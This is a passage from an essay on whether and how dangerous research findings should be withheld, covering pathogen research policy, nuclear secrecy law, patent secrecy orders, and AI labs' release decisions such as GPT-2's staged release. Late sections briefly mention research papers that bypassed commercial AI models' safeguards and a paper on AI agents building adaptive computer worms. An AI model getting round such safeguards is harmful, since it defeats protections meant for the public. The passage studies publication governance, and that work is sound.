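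Funding conditions have some influence on what scientists can publish. A plan to reduce risks may require them to warn a journal before submitting a paper or to limit what they share. The definition of serious consequences also includes information hazards, so an agency could refuse to fund a project because of what its results would teach others. RAND's disclosure framework makes the link between funding and publication more direct by including a review of the findings before publication.

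The policy doesn't prohibit purely computational work, such as building biological models or designing new agents on a computer, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the designed agents. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the White House will set up a group to watch developments where biology and AI meet, but that the policy does not call for banning AI in hazardous projects.

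The exemption makes sense if accidents are the main concern, because a design alone can't cause a laboratory accident. It makes less sense if the concern is misuse, because a detailed design is a data hazard even if its author does no laboratory work. A journal that receives such a paper has little more guidance than the editors had in 2003.

Another gap is research that the federal government doesn't fund. Institutions that take federal life-science funds must report relevant work that others pay for, but the prohibition covers only federal support. The government concedes that it would need new legislation to stop privately funded research. A foreign laboratory with no American money could repeat Fouchier's experiment and submit the results to any journal.

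### Reasons and objections

The government's main reason for a prohibition is that the benefits of some experiments can never justify their risks, so case-by-case review is unnecessary. In its *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH also appeals to every scientist's responsibility to weigh the benefits and risks of each experiment. These two reasons conflict, because a prohibition would add little if scientists could be relied on to do that weighing well.

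Some critics who favour strict rules object to the wording. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of this research, said that the policy's implementation could "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026). Both are possible because one university could read "significant negative societal consequences" to cover only pandemics, while another could include any result that might hurt farm exports.

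Part of the answer is in the text, which counts research as having the "potential" for an outcome only if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". This rules out results that are possible but highly unlikely. Agencies must also issue common review standards. These provisions help with how likely an outcome must be, but they don't settle how bad the consequences must be, and experts may disagree about both, as the board's members did in 2012.

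Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, goes further and thinks the policy is meant to discourage all kinds of infectious-disease research. Ordinary caution could have that effect whatever the intention. Suppose a project is worth one year's funding to a scientist, and there is a 5 per cent chance that an agency will later ban her from funding for five years for failing to declare it. That risk would cost her a quarter of a year's funding on average. She would then prefer a project without the risk if it were worth more than three-quarters as much, even if the original project was harmless.

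She could avoid most of that risk by declaring the project and waiting for the review. The US government also states that the policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products or of countermeasures against biological weapons. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on quick reviews and on reviewers letting harmless projects through. The early signs are discouraging. 虎嗅网 points out that about half the projects halted by the 2025 order were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the others concerned antibodies with no direct connection to a pathogen. Officials made those decisions before the new definitions, so the decisions show how broadly they read the old order. The new review body may be more selective.

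The American Society for Microbiology objects to the prohibition itself. It argued in a public statement, quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that shutting down these broad categories of research would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, welcomed the attempt to raise standards abroad but would rather spend money on safer facilities and training at home. Better facilities would reduce accidents but wouldn't stop someone from misusing a published result, which was the national board's worry in 2011. The government answers that some work is too dangerous to do anywhere.

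Other critics may reasonably find the policy too loose, since the scientist who wants the grant makes the first decision. The government uses audits and penalties to address that bias. Members of the new review body must also confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, but the funding agencies set up the body and make the final decision on each project. Harris objected to the old board's similar ties to NIH.

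### Waiting for the guidance

Universities can't be sure how to apply the policy until agencies publish detailed guidance. Funding agencies have 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance to research institutions. Department heads have 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to issue guidance for their own agencies. The independent review body was due within 90 days, by 18 October 2026.

NIH repeated the 90-day and 120-day deadlines in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July. In August, as a separate project, it published *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft policy on laboratory safety that would extend existing rules to all biohazards and reduce bureaucracy for low-risk research. As of early December 2026 there was no public sign of the NIH guidance, the review body or the list of foreign entities of concern, although an agency may have issued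 one of them with little publicity.

When the agencies miss a deadline, the scientists suffer for it, whereas a software vendor that is late with a patch risks embarrassing itself. This is because the default is suspension. The projects that NIH flagged in 2025 stay on hold until both the guidance and the review body exist, and the tuberculosis researchers whose work was flagged can do nothing to speed up either one.

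## Can the law decide in advance what may be published?

The US biology policy of July 2026 works mainly through funding, so scientists who don't want federal money can ignore most of it. A law can also bind people who have taken no money and made no promises. In 1939 a group of physicists tried to keep research on nuclear fission secret without such a law.

### The physicists' agreement

Weart's *Scientists with a secret* traces the idea to Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist. In the 1930s he had patented an early scheme for a nuclear chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In January 1939, by then in New York, he heard that uranium atoms could split. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, a bomb might be possible. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work secret, and Fermi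 answered, "Nuts!"

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris, that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject. He said he would send a cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. No cable came for weeks, and in March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilard had independently found the same thing. Fermi still disliked secrecy, but he accepted his colleagues' majority view and asked the *Physical Review* to hold the Columbia papers.

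Szilard's friends then cabled Paris with a plan. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had found what first, and the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised their support, as did another American group working on fission. In early April Joliot replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, and then said he would publish.

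Joliot believed in open science, and his group thought a bomb was many years away. They also needed to be first with discoveries to raise money for work on nuclear power. They doubted that everyone would keep to such an unusual agreement, which, as far as they knew, only two refugees supported. A mistaken American press release had also given them the impression that the main facts were already public. After Joliot refused, Columbia published too. A second French paper, on 22 April, convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

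Joliot defeated the plan alone, as in the unilateralist's curse, but only partly because he was optimistic about the risk. He would also have lost credit and funding if he had stayed silent while others published, and nobody could guarantee that the others would stay silent.

Secrecy worked better in 1940. Fermi and a graduate student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for building a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the measurement, but agreed when a senior colleague asked. German scientists later measured carbon wrongly, gave up on it and relied on a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

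That June, two physicists at Berkeley published an essential step towards making plutonium because they hadn't seen its connection with fission. Protests against their paper helped Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, who was asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of the National Research Council. The committee released harmless papers and circulated the rest to a few people, promising to publish them eventually with their original dates. Within weeks it controlled American publication on fission without any government order. Breit had the support of an official committee rather than only friends, as Szilard had, and by then France was falling to the German army.

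Szilard also suggested extra pay to compensate young physicists who held back papers, since they did not yet have reputations to rely on. The government committee he wrote to did almost nothing.

### Secret from the moment it exists

Congress made nuclear secrecy a matter of law in 1946. According to *Security Classification of Information*, the Atomic Energy Act continued the wartime bomb project's rigid controls. Its 1954 successor defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material, and on the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data the government has removed from the category.

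Such information is "born classified". Goodale (1979), in *'Born Classified'*, explains that under this theory the government doesn't have to show that an official classified the information or that anyone leaked it. A weapon design that a private citizen works out from library books is secret as soon as it exists. Officials still have discretion, mainly over what to release from the category, though they can also put some weapon design information back.

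The government tested this theory in court in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland and his editor, Erwin Knoll, argued that the information was already public and that readers needed it to judge nuclear policy. On 9 March, Judge Robert Warren temporarily banned publication, and later that month he issued a preliminary injunction.

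Warren set out his reasons in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), decided in the US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. US courts call an order against publication a prior restraint and presume it unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. Warren pointed out that those papers concerned events at least three years old, but he said the "most vital difference" between the cases was that Congress had passed a specific statute on nuclear data.

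He accepted that nobody could use the article to build a bomb in a basement, but he thought it might save a medium-sized country some time. Even if much of the material was public, he reasoned, Morland had needed skill to find the relevant parts and put them together. This is the composition problem that Ovadya and Whittlestone described.

Warren then compared the two possible mistakes. Wrongly banning the article would damage press freedom, but a later court could correct the error, whereas wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The argument is powerful, but it could also support a ban on almost any research with a terrible worst case. If the disaster is 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful ban, a ban is justified whenever publication has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the disaster, and nobody can estimate such small chances. In this case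 the statute confined the argument to nuclear data.

The Federation of American Scientists, whose members included half of America's Nobel laureates, urged the two sides to settle out of court. It warned that genetic engineering might one day raise the same problem.

Meanwhile the ban drew more people to the subject. Knoll told Minnesota Public Radio (1979) that the *Milwaukee Sentinel* had sent a reporter into public libraries. According to the US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin (1979), the magazine asked Warren to reconsider, arguing that later articles had made the injunction useless. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* reports that other newspapers published the information, the government gave up, and *The Progressive* printed the article in November. Because the government withdrew, no appeals court ruled on whether the Act can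 stop a private publisher.

The ban lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. Warren had argued that even a delay could matter with weapons this destructive, but nobody knows whether this one did.

### Patents, classification and exports

Other laws apply only after some further event, such as a patent application or a transfer abroad.

| Legal tool | What triggers it | Who decides | How it ends |
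|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted data | The information fits the definition in the Act | Congress, in advance | Officials release the data |
| Secrecy order | Someone applies for a patent | A government agency, through the patent office | The order lapses or officials withdraw it |
| Classification | An official finds that release would harm national security | An official with authority to classify | Officials declassify the information |
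| Export control | Someone sends listed technology abroad | The national export authority | The authority grants a licence |
| Grant or contract condition | A researcher accepts money or access | The funder or employer | The review finishes or its time runs out |

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers patent applications whose publication the government considers "detrimental to national security". Under a secrecy order, the patent office withholds the patent and the inventor must not reveal the invention (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). Each order lasts one year and is renewable, according to PolicyRisk's *USPTO Seeks Comments on Updating Patent Secrecy and Export License Forms*, a summary of an official notice. Officials renew most orders each year (Federation of American Scientists, 2017).

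An expiry date does very little if officials renew by habit. Aftergood, in *Invention Secrecy Activity*, counts 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* gives 6,543 for 2025, after 102 new orders and 30 withdrawals, which is consistent with Aftergood's total. From 2020 to 2024 the government imposed 674 orders and withdrew 81. With roughly 6,000 in force, an order had little more than a 1 per cent chance of ending within those five years.

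Most of these orders cover inventions that the government helped develop. Orders on private inventors are harder to defend because they restrict private speech, but as of 2007 nobody had successfully challenged one in court, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Up Slightly* (2007).

Public protest has worked better. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the case of George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee whose university tried to patent his encryption device in 1977. The patent office ordered him to keep its principles secret or face two years in prison. It gave no reasons or end date and did not explain how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a secrecy order for a cheap voice scrambler. According to Reason's *Data Privacy*, they heard that the army was responsible, but government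 files later showed that it was the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, and that the army's reviewer had advised against secrecy. Both cases reached the press, and the government lifted both orders in 1978.

A secrecy order also depends on the inventor applying for a patent. An agency could seek an order if the hypothetical laboratory applied for a US patent on its method for finding software flaws, but the 1951 Act would not apply if the laboratory posted the method online instead.

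Classification covers much more. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), known as NSDD-189, made classification the only approved way to restrict federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories, except where a statute provides otherwise. The Reagan administration worried that the Soviet bloc was acquiring American technology, but a study it had co-sponsored found that little of it came from universities and open publication. The directive requires agencies to decide whether to classify a project before funding it.

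This binds the government as well as the scientist. An agency that failed to classify a project can't impose a vaguer restriction when it dislikes the results. It can still classify them, because the directive also requires periodic reviews. The commitment is fairly weak in law, since a president can revoke a directive and Congress can add its own restrictions.

NSDD-189 defines fundamental research as research whose results people "ordinarily" publish and share broadly. COGR noted in 2001 that such work at universities was also exempt from US export controls. The European Union's exemption depended instead on the purpose of the research, a difference that mattered when Ron Fouchier wanted to publish his bird flu paper.

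### A licence to publish

When Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, the US biosecurity board could only give advice, but the Dutch government had a law it could enforce. *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017) explains that the EU rules then in force required a licence to send listed dual-use technology outside the EU, even by email. The list included highly pathogenic H5 viruses, so sending the manuscript to an American journal counted as an export. No European government had ever applied the rules to a scientific paper in this way.

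Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export licence because he was "convinced we do not need one", according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. The maximum penalty for publishing without a licence was six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. He applied under protest after the government discussed the paper with scientists and security experts, and received the licence on 27 April 2012. His employer, Erasmus Medical Center, then challenged the requirement.

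The case depended on two exemptions, for information already in the public domain and for "basic scientific research". Fouchier argued that his methods were well known and that he only wanted to understand how the virus could spread between mammals. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. It found that he had gone beyond known methods and that making the virus airborne was a practical goal. According to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013), the court also held that scientists have no right to decide for themselves whether their work is basic. If they did, an author who badly wanted to publish could avoid the rule by calling the work basic.

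Fouchier objected that hundreds of papers a year would need licences under this reading. This is a real difficulty, because a study can seek basic knowledge by achieving something practical. But the political scientist Koos van der Bruggen observes in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) that Fouchier had weakened his case by presenting the work elsewhere as a way to prevent bird flu or develop vaccines.

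In 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled the Haarlem ruling on procedural grounds. Fouchier had already received his licence, so he had suffered no harm for a court to remedy, and the lower court should not have heard the case. The judges did not decide whether the research was basic or whether the government could demand a licence. Van der Bruggen said the general view was that researchers still had to apply for one, and that anyone who objected should sue first. That would be a hard choice for an author with a rival close behind, since this case had taken about three years.

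Enemark's main criticism is that the law allowed only full publication or a ban. He proposes a third option, a licence to send the complete findings to a list of named recipients. This would give managed access the legal basis that the American board had lacked. However, he would also have the government share the findings with every state that has joined the Biological Weapons Convention, to avoid suspicion of secret weapons work. Sharing them with that many governments might make them hard to keep secret for long.

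Héau (2025), of the peace research institute SIPRI, reports that export controls are still difficult to apply at universities and calls for researchers to be more aware of the controls.

### Why a promise is easier to enforce than a ban

A judge who bans publication has to predict the harm from a text the public hasn't read, so the public can't check the prediction. Knoll complained that the injunction prevented him even from discussing the article's contents, which made it hard to explain what the case was about. If the government prosecutes someone after publication, people can at least compare the text with the alleged harm.

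Conditions that people accept in advance raise fewer of these problems, because a court can treat them as promises made in exchange for money or access. People who handle classified information in the United States sign a nondisclosure agreement, and the Department of Defense (1989) issued guidance on it. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take what Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had earned from a book he published without the review he had promised to seek. The government had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book revealed no classified intelligence, so it won without proving the kind of harm that Warren had required in the *Progressive* case.

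The timing also makes a condition easier to accept. A scientist who dislikes the terms of a grant can turn it down and work on something else, but a scientist whose finished paper is banned may lose years of work.

Wallerstein describes how the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American research, used such a condition. In 1980 the NSA warned the NSF that two proposed cryptography projects, by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, could produce results too sensitive to publish. The NSF funded Adleman on the condition that he report any results that might need classification and delay publishing them while the government reviewed them. The government had 60 days to finish its review, and if it took longer, he was free to publish. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to the wording and negotiated its own version. This shows one limit of consent, since a less prominent applicant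 may have to accept a condition that a famous university can negotiate.

At the same time, a group of nine mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and lawyers, including the NSA's general counsel, was looking for a way to handle cryptography papers not funded by such a grant. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and couldn't judge how much secrecy was necessary. It recommended a voluntary scheme in which authors would send manuscripts to the NSA when they sent them to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and explain its objections as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA and three by the president's science adviser, but nobody had to follow the committee's advice.

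By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found security problems in two, which it resolved to everyone's satisfaction. That is a good record, but it includes only authors who were willing to submit. Davida, a member of the group, opposed any restraint and feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one. The NSA worried instead that one "blockbuster" paper might slip through.

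Wallerstein doubted that the scheme would suit other fields. Cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA also used cryptography itself and could judge the papers well. But its interests differed from the public's. It wanted foreign codes to stay weak, while American businesses needed strong codes to prevent fraud.

### Old lists, borders and curious readers

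The main strength of law is that it binds people who disagree with it. Fouchier thought the licence requirement was absurd but still applied for a licence within weeks. Law can also solve part of Joliot's problem, because a researcher who must stay silent knows that rivals in the same country must too.

A national law does not bind rivals abroad. An American secrecy law in 1939 would have stopped Fermi but left Joliot free to publish. Dutch law did not apply to Yoshihiro Kawaoka's similar bird flu paper because it came from Wisconsin. Van der Bruggen pointed out that, formally, a Dutch scientist would need no licence to publish in a Dutch journal, even though readers around the world could have the paper within minutes.

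Lists also go out of date. In 2013 Fouchier was planning experiments on H7N9, a different bird flu that had killed 43 people that year, and noted that the EU list didn't include it. Millett and Rutten (2020), in *COVID-19, SARS-CoV-2, and Export Controls*, found that export lists based on how biologists classify viruses left it unclear whether the new coronavirus was covered. They consider lists based on what an organism does, which is closer to the American policy of 2026. Such lists should stay current longer, but reviewers have to judge whether each case fits, and scientists can be less sure beforehand whether their work is covered.

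Secrecy can also reveal what it is meant to hide. During the war, Time reported that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it was appearing once a month instead of twice. In 1940, Soviet physicists had noticed that well-known American names were disappearing from the journals and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb. A published law that specifies exactly which findings are dangerous creates a similar attention hazard. Officials can avoid this by keeping their criteria secret, but then people like Davida learn that a subject is forbidden only after they have finished the work.

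## How have AI researchers decided what to publish?

AI researchers have mostly decided for themselves what to publish. No statute makes their findings secret from the start, and no national board reviews their manuscripts. They customarily posted the paper, the code and often the trained model online for anyone to download. Because a trained model is a working tool, this practice released product hazards along with the science. In 2019 OpenAI, then a small laboratory in San Francisco, departed from this practice with its GPT-2 model.

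### GPT-2 in four steps

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2, a model that can write whole passages by repeatedly predicting the next word, and explained why the company was withholding the full version. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, fake social media posts, and produce spam. It released a much smaller version, called the decision "an experiment", and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

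The versions differed in their number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Larger versions wrote more coherently.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What others did around then |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | In January, Google researchers had described a related design |
| May | 355 million | The developers of Grover, a similar model, released small versions and their training code |
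| August | 774 million | Two days later, two students released their own version of the largest model |
| November | 1.5 billion | In September, Salesforce had released a slightly larger model |

Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews, reconstructs how OpenAI reached its decision. Staff had been playing with the model for months. One senior employee used it to generate false stories about Brexit and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and his colleagues grew more worried when they saw them. People told him not to release the model before the American elections of November 2018.

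OpenAI's staff also wanted to start changing publishing habits while the stakes were low, because they expected AI to become far more dangerous and thought the habits would take years to change. They had noticed that Google's researchers listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of their design, and they wanted to shape the debate before Google released something similar.

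OpenAI committed to very little of this in advance. In its charter a year earlier, it had predicted that safety concerns would reduce its publishing, but it hadn't said which work it would withhold. In February it promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and it didn't describe a staged release until May. In August it planned to release the largest model "in a few months", unless its partners' findings or signs of misuse led it to reconsider. By November larger models were already public, but OpenAI kept to the plan to give other developers a complete test case.

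### What the wait taught

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used the delay to monitor online forums where people had previously organised disinformation. The team found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, but the people involved showed little technical skill, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The team thought that press coverage of the February announcement had prompted the discussion, which would make the warning an attention hazard. It also conceded that it couldn't see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

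OpenAI gave four outside research groups access to the larger GPT-2 models under legal agreements. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the versions. The average scores were 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest. Because the largest model scored only slightly higher than the 774-million-parameter one, OpenAI became more willing to release it. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, which counted against release.

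The model's output turned out to be hard to detect. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95 per cent of text from the largest model, which the company judged too low for the detector to be used alone. If one article in 100 were machine-written and the detector were right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds, then among 10,000 articles it would catch 95 of the 100 fakes but also wrongly flag 495 articles written by people. About five in six of the flagged articles would therefore be human-written.

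These findings are useful, but OpenAI released the largest model mainly because nobody had seen the smaller ones do much harm. It had released those smaller models because they seemed less dangerous.

### Who went along with it

OpenAI could delay the spread of the technology only if everyone else who could build it also waited. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and it described coordination among them as "difficult, but possible".

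Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back their largest Grover models until September, mostly to avoid offending colleagues. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, thought withholding models from researchers was the greater danger, because nobody could then build defences. When researchers emailed him, he looked up their names on Google and then sent them the largest model.

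In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had rebuilt the largest GPT-2 and intended to release it. He had spent about 200 hours on the project and used roughly $43,000 of free computing from Google. OpenAI's head of policy explained to him how propagandists might use such a model, but Leahy still leaned towards release. A researcher from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies how to make superintelligent AI safe, then conceded that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but argued that laboratories should be able to take their time over a release without others undercutting them. This persuaded Leahy not to release his model, which later proved much weaker than he had believed.

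Nobody dissuaded Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, from releasing their version in August. They too had free computing from Google, worth $500,000, but Gokaslan thought a patient person could replicate the model for under $10,000. Google's cloud team wanted to show off its hardware, though it asked the students to release their model quietly. Nvidia, which sells competing chips, published code for training even larger models but kept its own model private. The companies that sold the computing power had a commercial reason to make replication easier.

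Shevlane calls the staged release a "partial success" that kept a comparable model out of a malicious person's reach for about four to seven months. That seems fair, and it implies that the last part of OpenAI's nine-month delay achieved little. Gokaslan and Cohen's version had been available for 11 weeks when OpenAI released its own.

OpenAI's strict limits on access also encouraged replication. The Grover team and the Brown students wanted to study GPT-2, and they built their own models after failing to get adequate access. The invented laboratory could make the same mistake with its method for finding software flaws. If it turns away a capable defender who can rebuild the method cheaply, there will soon be a second copy that the laboratory doesn't control.

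Companies were better than universities at holding models back. Hugging Face and the Israeli company AI21 both followed OpenAI's schedule, although AI21 thought the fears were exaggerated. A company has managers, lawyers and press officers who can stop a release, whereas a university rarely prevents its researchers from publishing. Companies can also use this power for worse purposes. In 2020 Google's reviewers asked Google researcher Timnit Gebru to hold back a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said the paper fell short of its standards, but many outsiders suspected that the company wanted to suppress criticism. Gebru left Google.

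### Danger as a boast

Many researchers never thought GPT-2 was special. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that some thought the original decision to withhold the full model was a smart precaution, while others thought it was "a publicity stunt". One researcher joked that GPT-2 was "dangerous now" because it had beaten the previous record on a standard test by 0.8 points.

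AI usually advances through many small papers, and it is hard to say at which paper the research becomes dangerous. A laboratory that singles out its own model as dangerous is also claiming a breakthrough, and rivals notice that it is claiming credit. OpenAI was also raising money at the time.

Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the field needed better ways to weigh benefits against harms, simpler arrangements for sharing models with vetted researchers, and more communication between laboratories about unpublished work. However, each new partner is another possible source of a leak. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through its own servers before letting people download it. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the model leaked after 12 days. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral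 "staged release board" choose who gets early access. Auditors could then report bad results without worrying that the developer would shut them out.

In 2020 OpenAI kept GPT-3, which took over 100 times as much computing to train as GPT-2, on its own servers and sold access to it. This let OpenAI monitor use, vet developers and cut off anyone who broke its rules, which was much more effective than asking other groups to wait. GPT-3 was also OpenAI's first commercial product, so the company now had a financial reason as well as a safety reason to restrict access.

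### The search for a common rule

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, started looking for a shared approach soon after the GPT-2 announcement. In March 2019 it held a dinner with OpenAI at which guests played the review panel of an imaginary company and decided whether to publish an invented breakthrough. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, report that many guests thought it easier to prevent misuse when designing a project than after finishing it. The guests also recognised that withholding a result might delay similar work elsewhere by only months or a few years.

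The organisers then surveyed 20 researchers, a sample they admit was unscientific. One group still preferred openness in almost all cases, another thought review before publication might be useful, and a third favoured sharing within trusted circles. The researchers agreed that if the field restricted publication at all, it should adopt common standards instead of letting each organisation invent its own.

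The Partnership on AI later published six recommendations for individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. It asked researchers to be more open about what their work might lead to. It asked research leaders to review possible consequences earlier in a project and to praise staff who identify harmful ones. It asked conferences to consider such consequences in peer review and to set up a separate process for papers that raise serious risks.

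None of these procedures settles whether to publish a particular paper. The "timed release", one of the Partnership's suggested release strategies, comes closer to pre-commitment. Researchers announce a publication date, which gives others time to prepare and makes it awkward for the researchers to change their minds.

The Partnership also listed ways that uncoordinated caution could fail. A conference might reject a paper because its authors withheld data that the rules required. A researcher who kept a discovery quiet might lose credit for it, since AI researchers had no way to register a finding without publishing it. Gregory Breit's committee had solved that problem for nuclear physicists in 1940 by promising to print delayed papers with their original dates.

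### Two standing defaults

Some organisations have set a default for what they publish. In November 2018, three months before the GPT-2 announcement, MIRI's director, Nate Soares, said that most of its results would stay internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. MIRI worried that some of its ideas might speed up the development of dangerous AI. It also wanted its researchers to pursue ideas without first asking whether they would be safe to share.

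MIRI sold no products, so it had no obvious commercial reason for secrecy, and secrecy made its work harder for donors and possible recruits to judge. The safety motive is therefore fairly credible. The downside of secrecy became clearer in 2020, when MIRI announced that the research behind the policy had largely failed. Because MIRI had published so little of that research, outsiders could learn almost nothing from the failure.

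Google DeepMind has long published a great deal. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers now often had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. Researchers could still usually publish their work. Some current and former staff attributed the change to competition.

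Safety and commercial motives are hard to separate because both are often reasons to withhold the same paper. A technique that makes a model much more capable is valuable to rivals and may also help people who want to cause harm. The Partnership on AI had warned of companies that would protect their intellectual property "under the guise of social responsibility". The length of a delay can help distinguish the motives, because a delay for safety should end when defences are ready and a commercial delay should end when rivals have caught up. A standard six-month delay doesn't fit either motive very well, although the word "strategic" suggests the commercial one.

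A company concerned about safety would withhold dangerous papers with no commercial value and publish valuable papers that pose no danger, while a company concerned about rivals would do the opposite. Outsiders can't tell which of these a company is doing because they never see the withheld papers. An outside reviewer could tell if the company let them read those papers.

### What authors do when left to themselves

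Many researchers have neither a company policy nor a default to follow. *Recognition Without Mitigation*, the audit of 54 papers on AI agents built for hacking, shows what some of them do. They released code or prompts in 27 of the papers. They acknowledged in 31 that others might misuse the work, but took a concrete countermeasure in only 8. A countermeasure could mean restricting access to the code, reporting a newly found flaw, or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers.

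Of the 31 papers that mentioned possible misuse, 19 (61 per cent) came with code or prompts, compared with 8 of the 23 (35 per cent) that didn't mention it. This may be because researchers who share their code write more thorough papers. Still, a paragraph on ethics is clearly a poor sign that researchers have restricted what they release.

Only four papers cite security reasons for withholding or restricting code. Another 23 don't mention whether the code is available. Some of those teams may have been cautious, and others may just not have got round to posting it. Nearly all the teams, 49 of the 54, described how they had protected their own experiments from accidents. In nine papers, researchers bypassed the safeguards of a commercial AI model, and none reported telling the model's developer.

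These figures cover what authors wrote down, and some may have taken precautions they didn't mention. Publishing code can also help defenders, so the 27 releases aren't necessarily mistakes. But one would expect this pattern if authors have a publication bias.

Most of the papers predate the ethics rules that six leading computer security conferences had in place for 2026. All six can now reject a paper that breaks their rules. The strictest, USENIX Security, asks authors to describe how they have reduced the risks or list those that remain. *Recognition Without Mitigation* predicts that the rules may change little, because authors can satisfy most of them by discussing harms without preventing any.

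*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a June 2026 paper, is an example of greater caution. Its discussion of misuse comes before the introduction. As the guests at the 2019 dinner had recommended, the team limited the danger while designing the project, leaving out improvements that would have made the worm harder to detect. Besides informing the Canadian government, the team took advice from its university before publishing. For each sensitive detail in the paper, it weighed how much other researchers needed the detail against how much it would help an attacker.

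The team cites USENIX's rules as an example of the standards it followed, but those rules left nearly every choice to the team's judgement. The university and the government influenced the result. The team itself concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks, and readers can't fully check that conclusion without the details the team removed.

### A model for selected partners

The leading laboratories face these choices with far more powerful systems. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Instead, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model to help them secure their software.

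No published rule required Anthropic to restrict the model. The company has a policy that ties safeguards to capability thresholds, but it stated in its report on the model that the policy was not the reason for the restriction. Anthropic therefore used its judgement to decide almost everything, including whether to restrict the model, which organisations to admit, and what they could tell others. In June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

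This flexibility had advantages. A rule that covered only dangers Anthropic had already defined would have allowed the model's release, and a rigid ban might have kept it from the defenders who could use it. But Anthropic alone decided who would get access first, and organisations outside the programme had no way to appeal.

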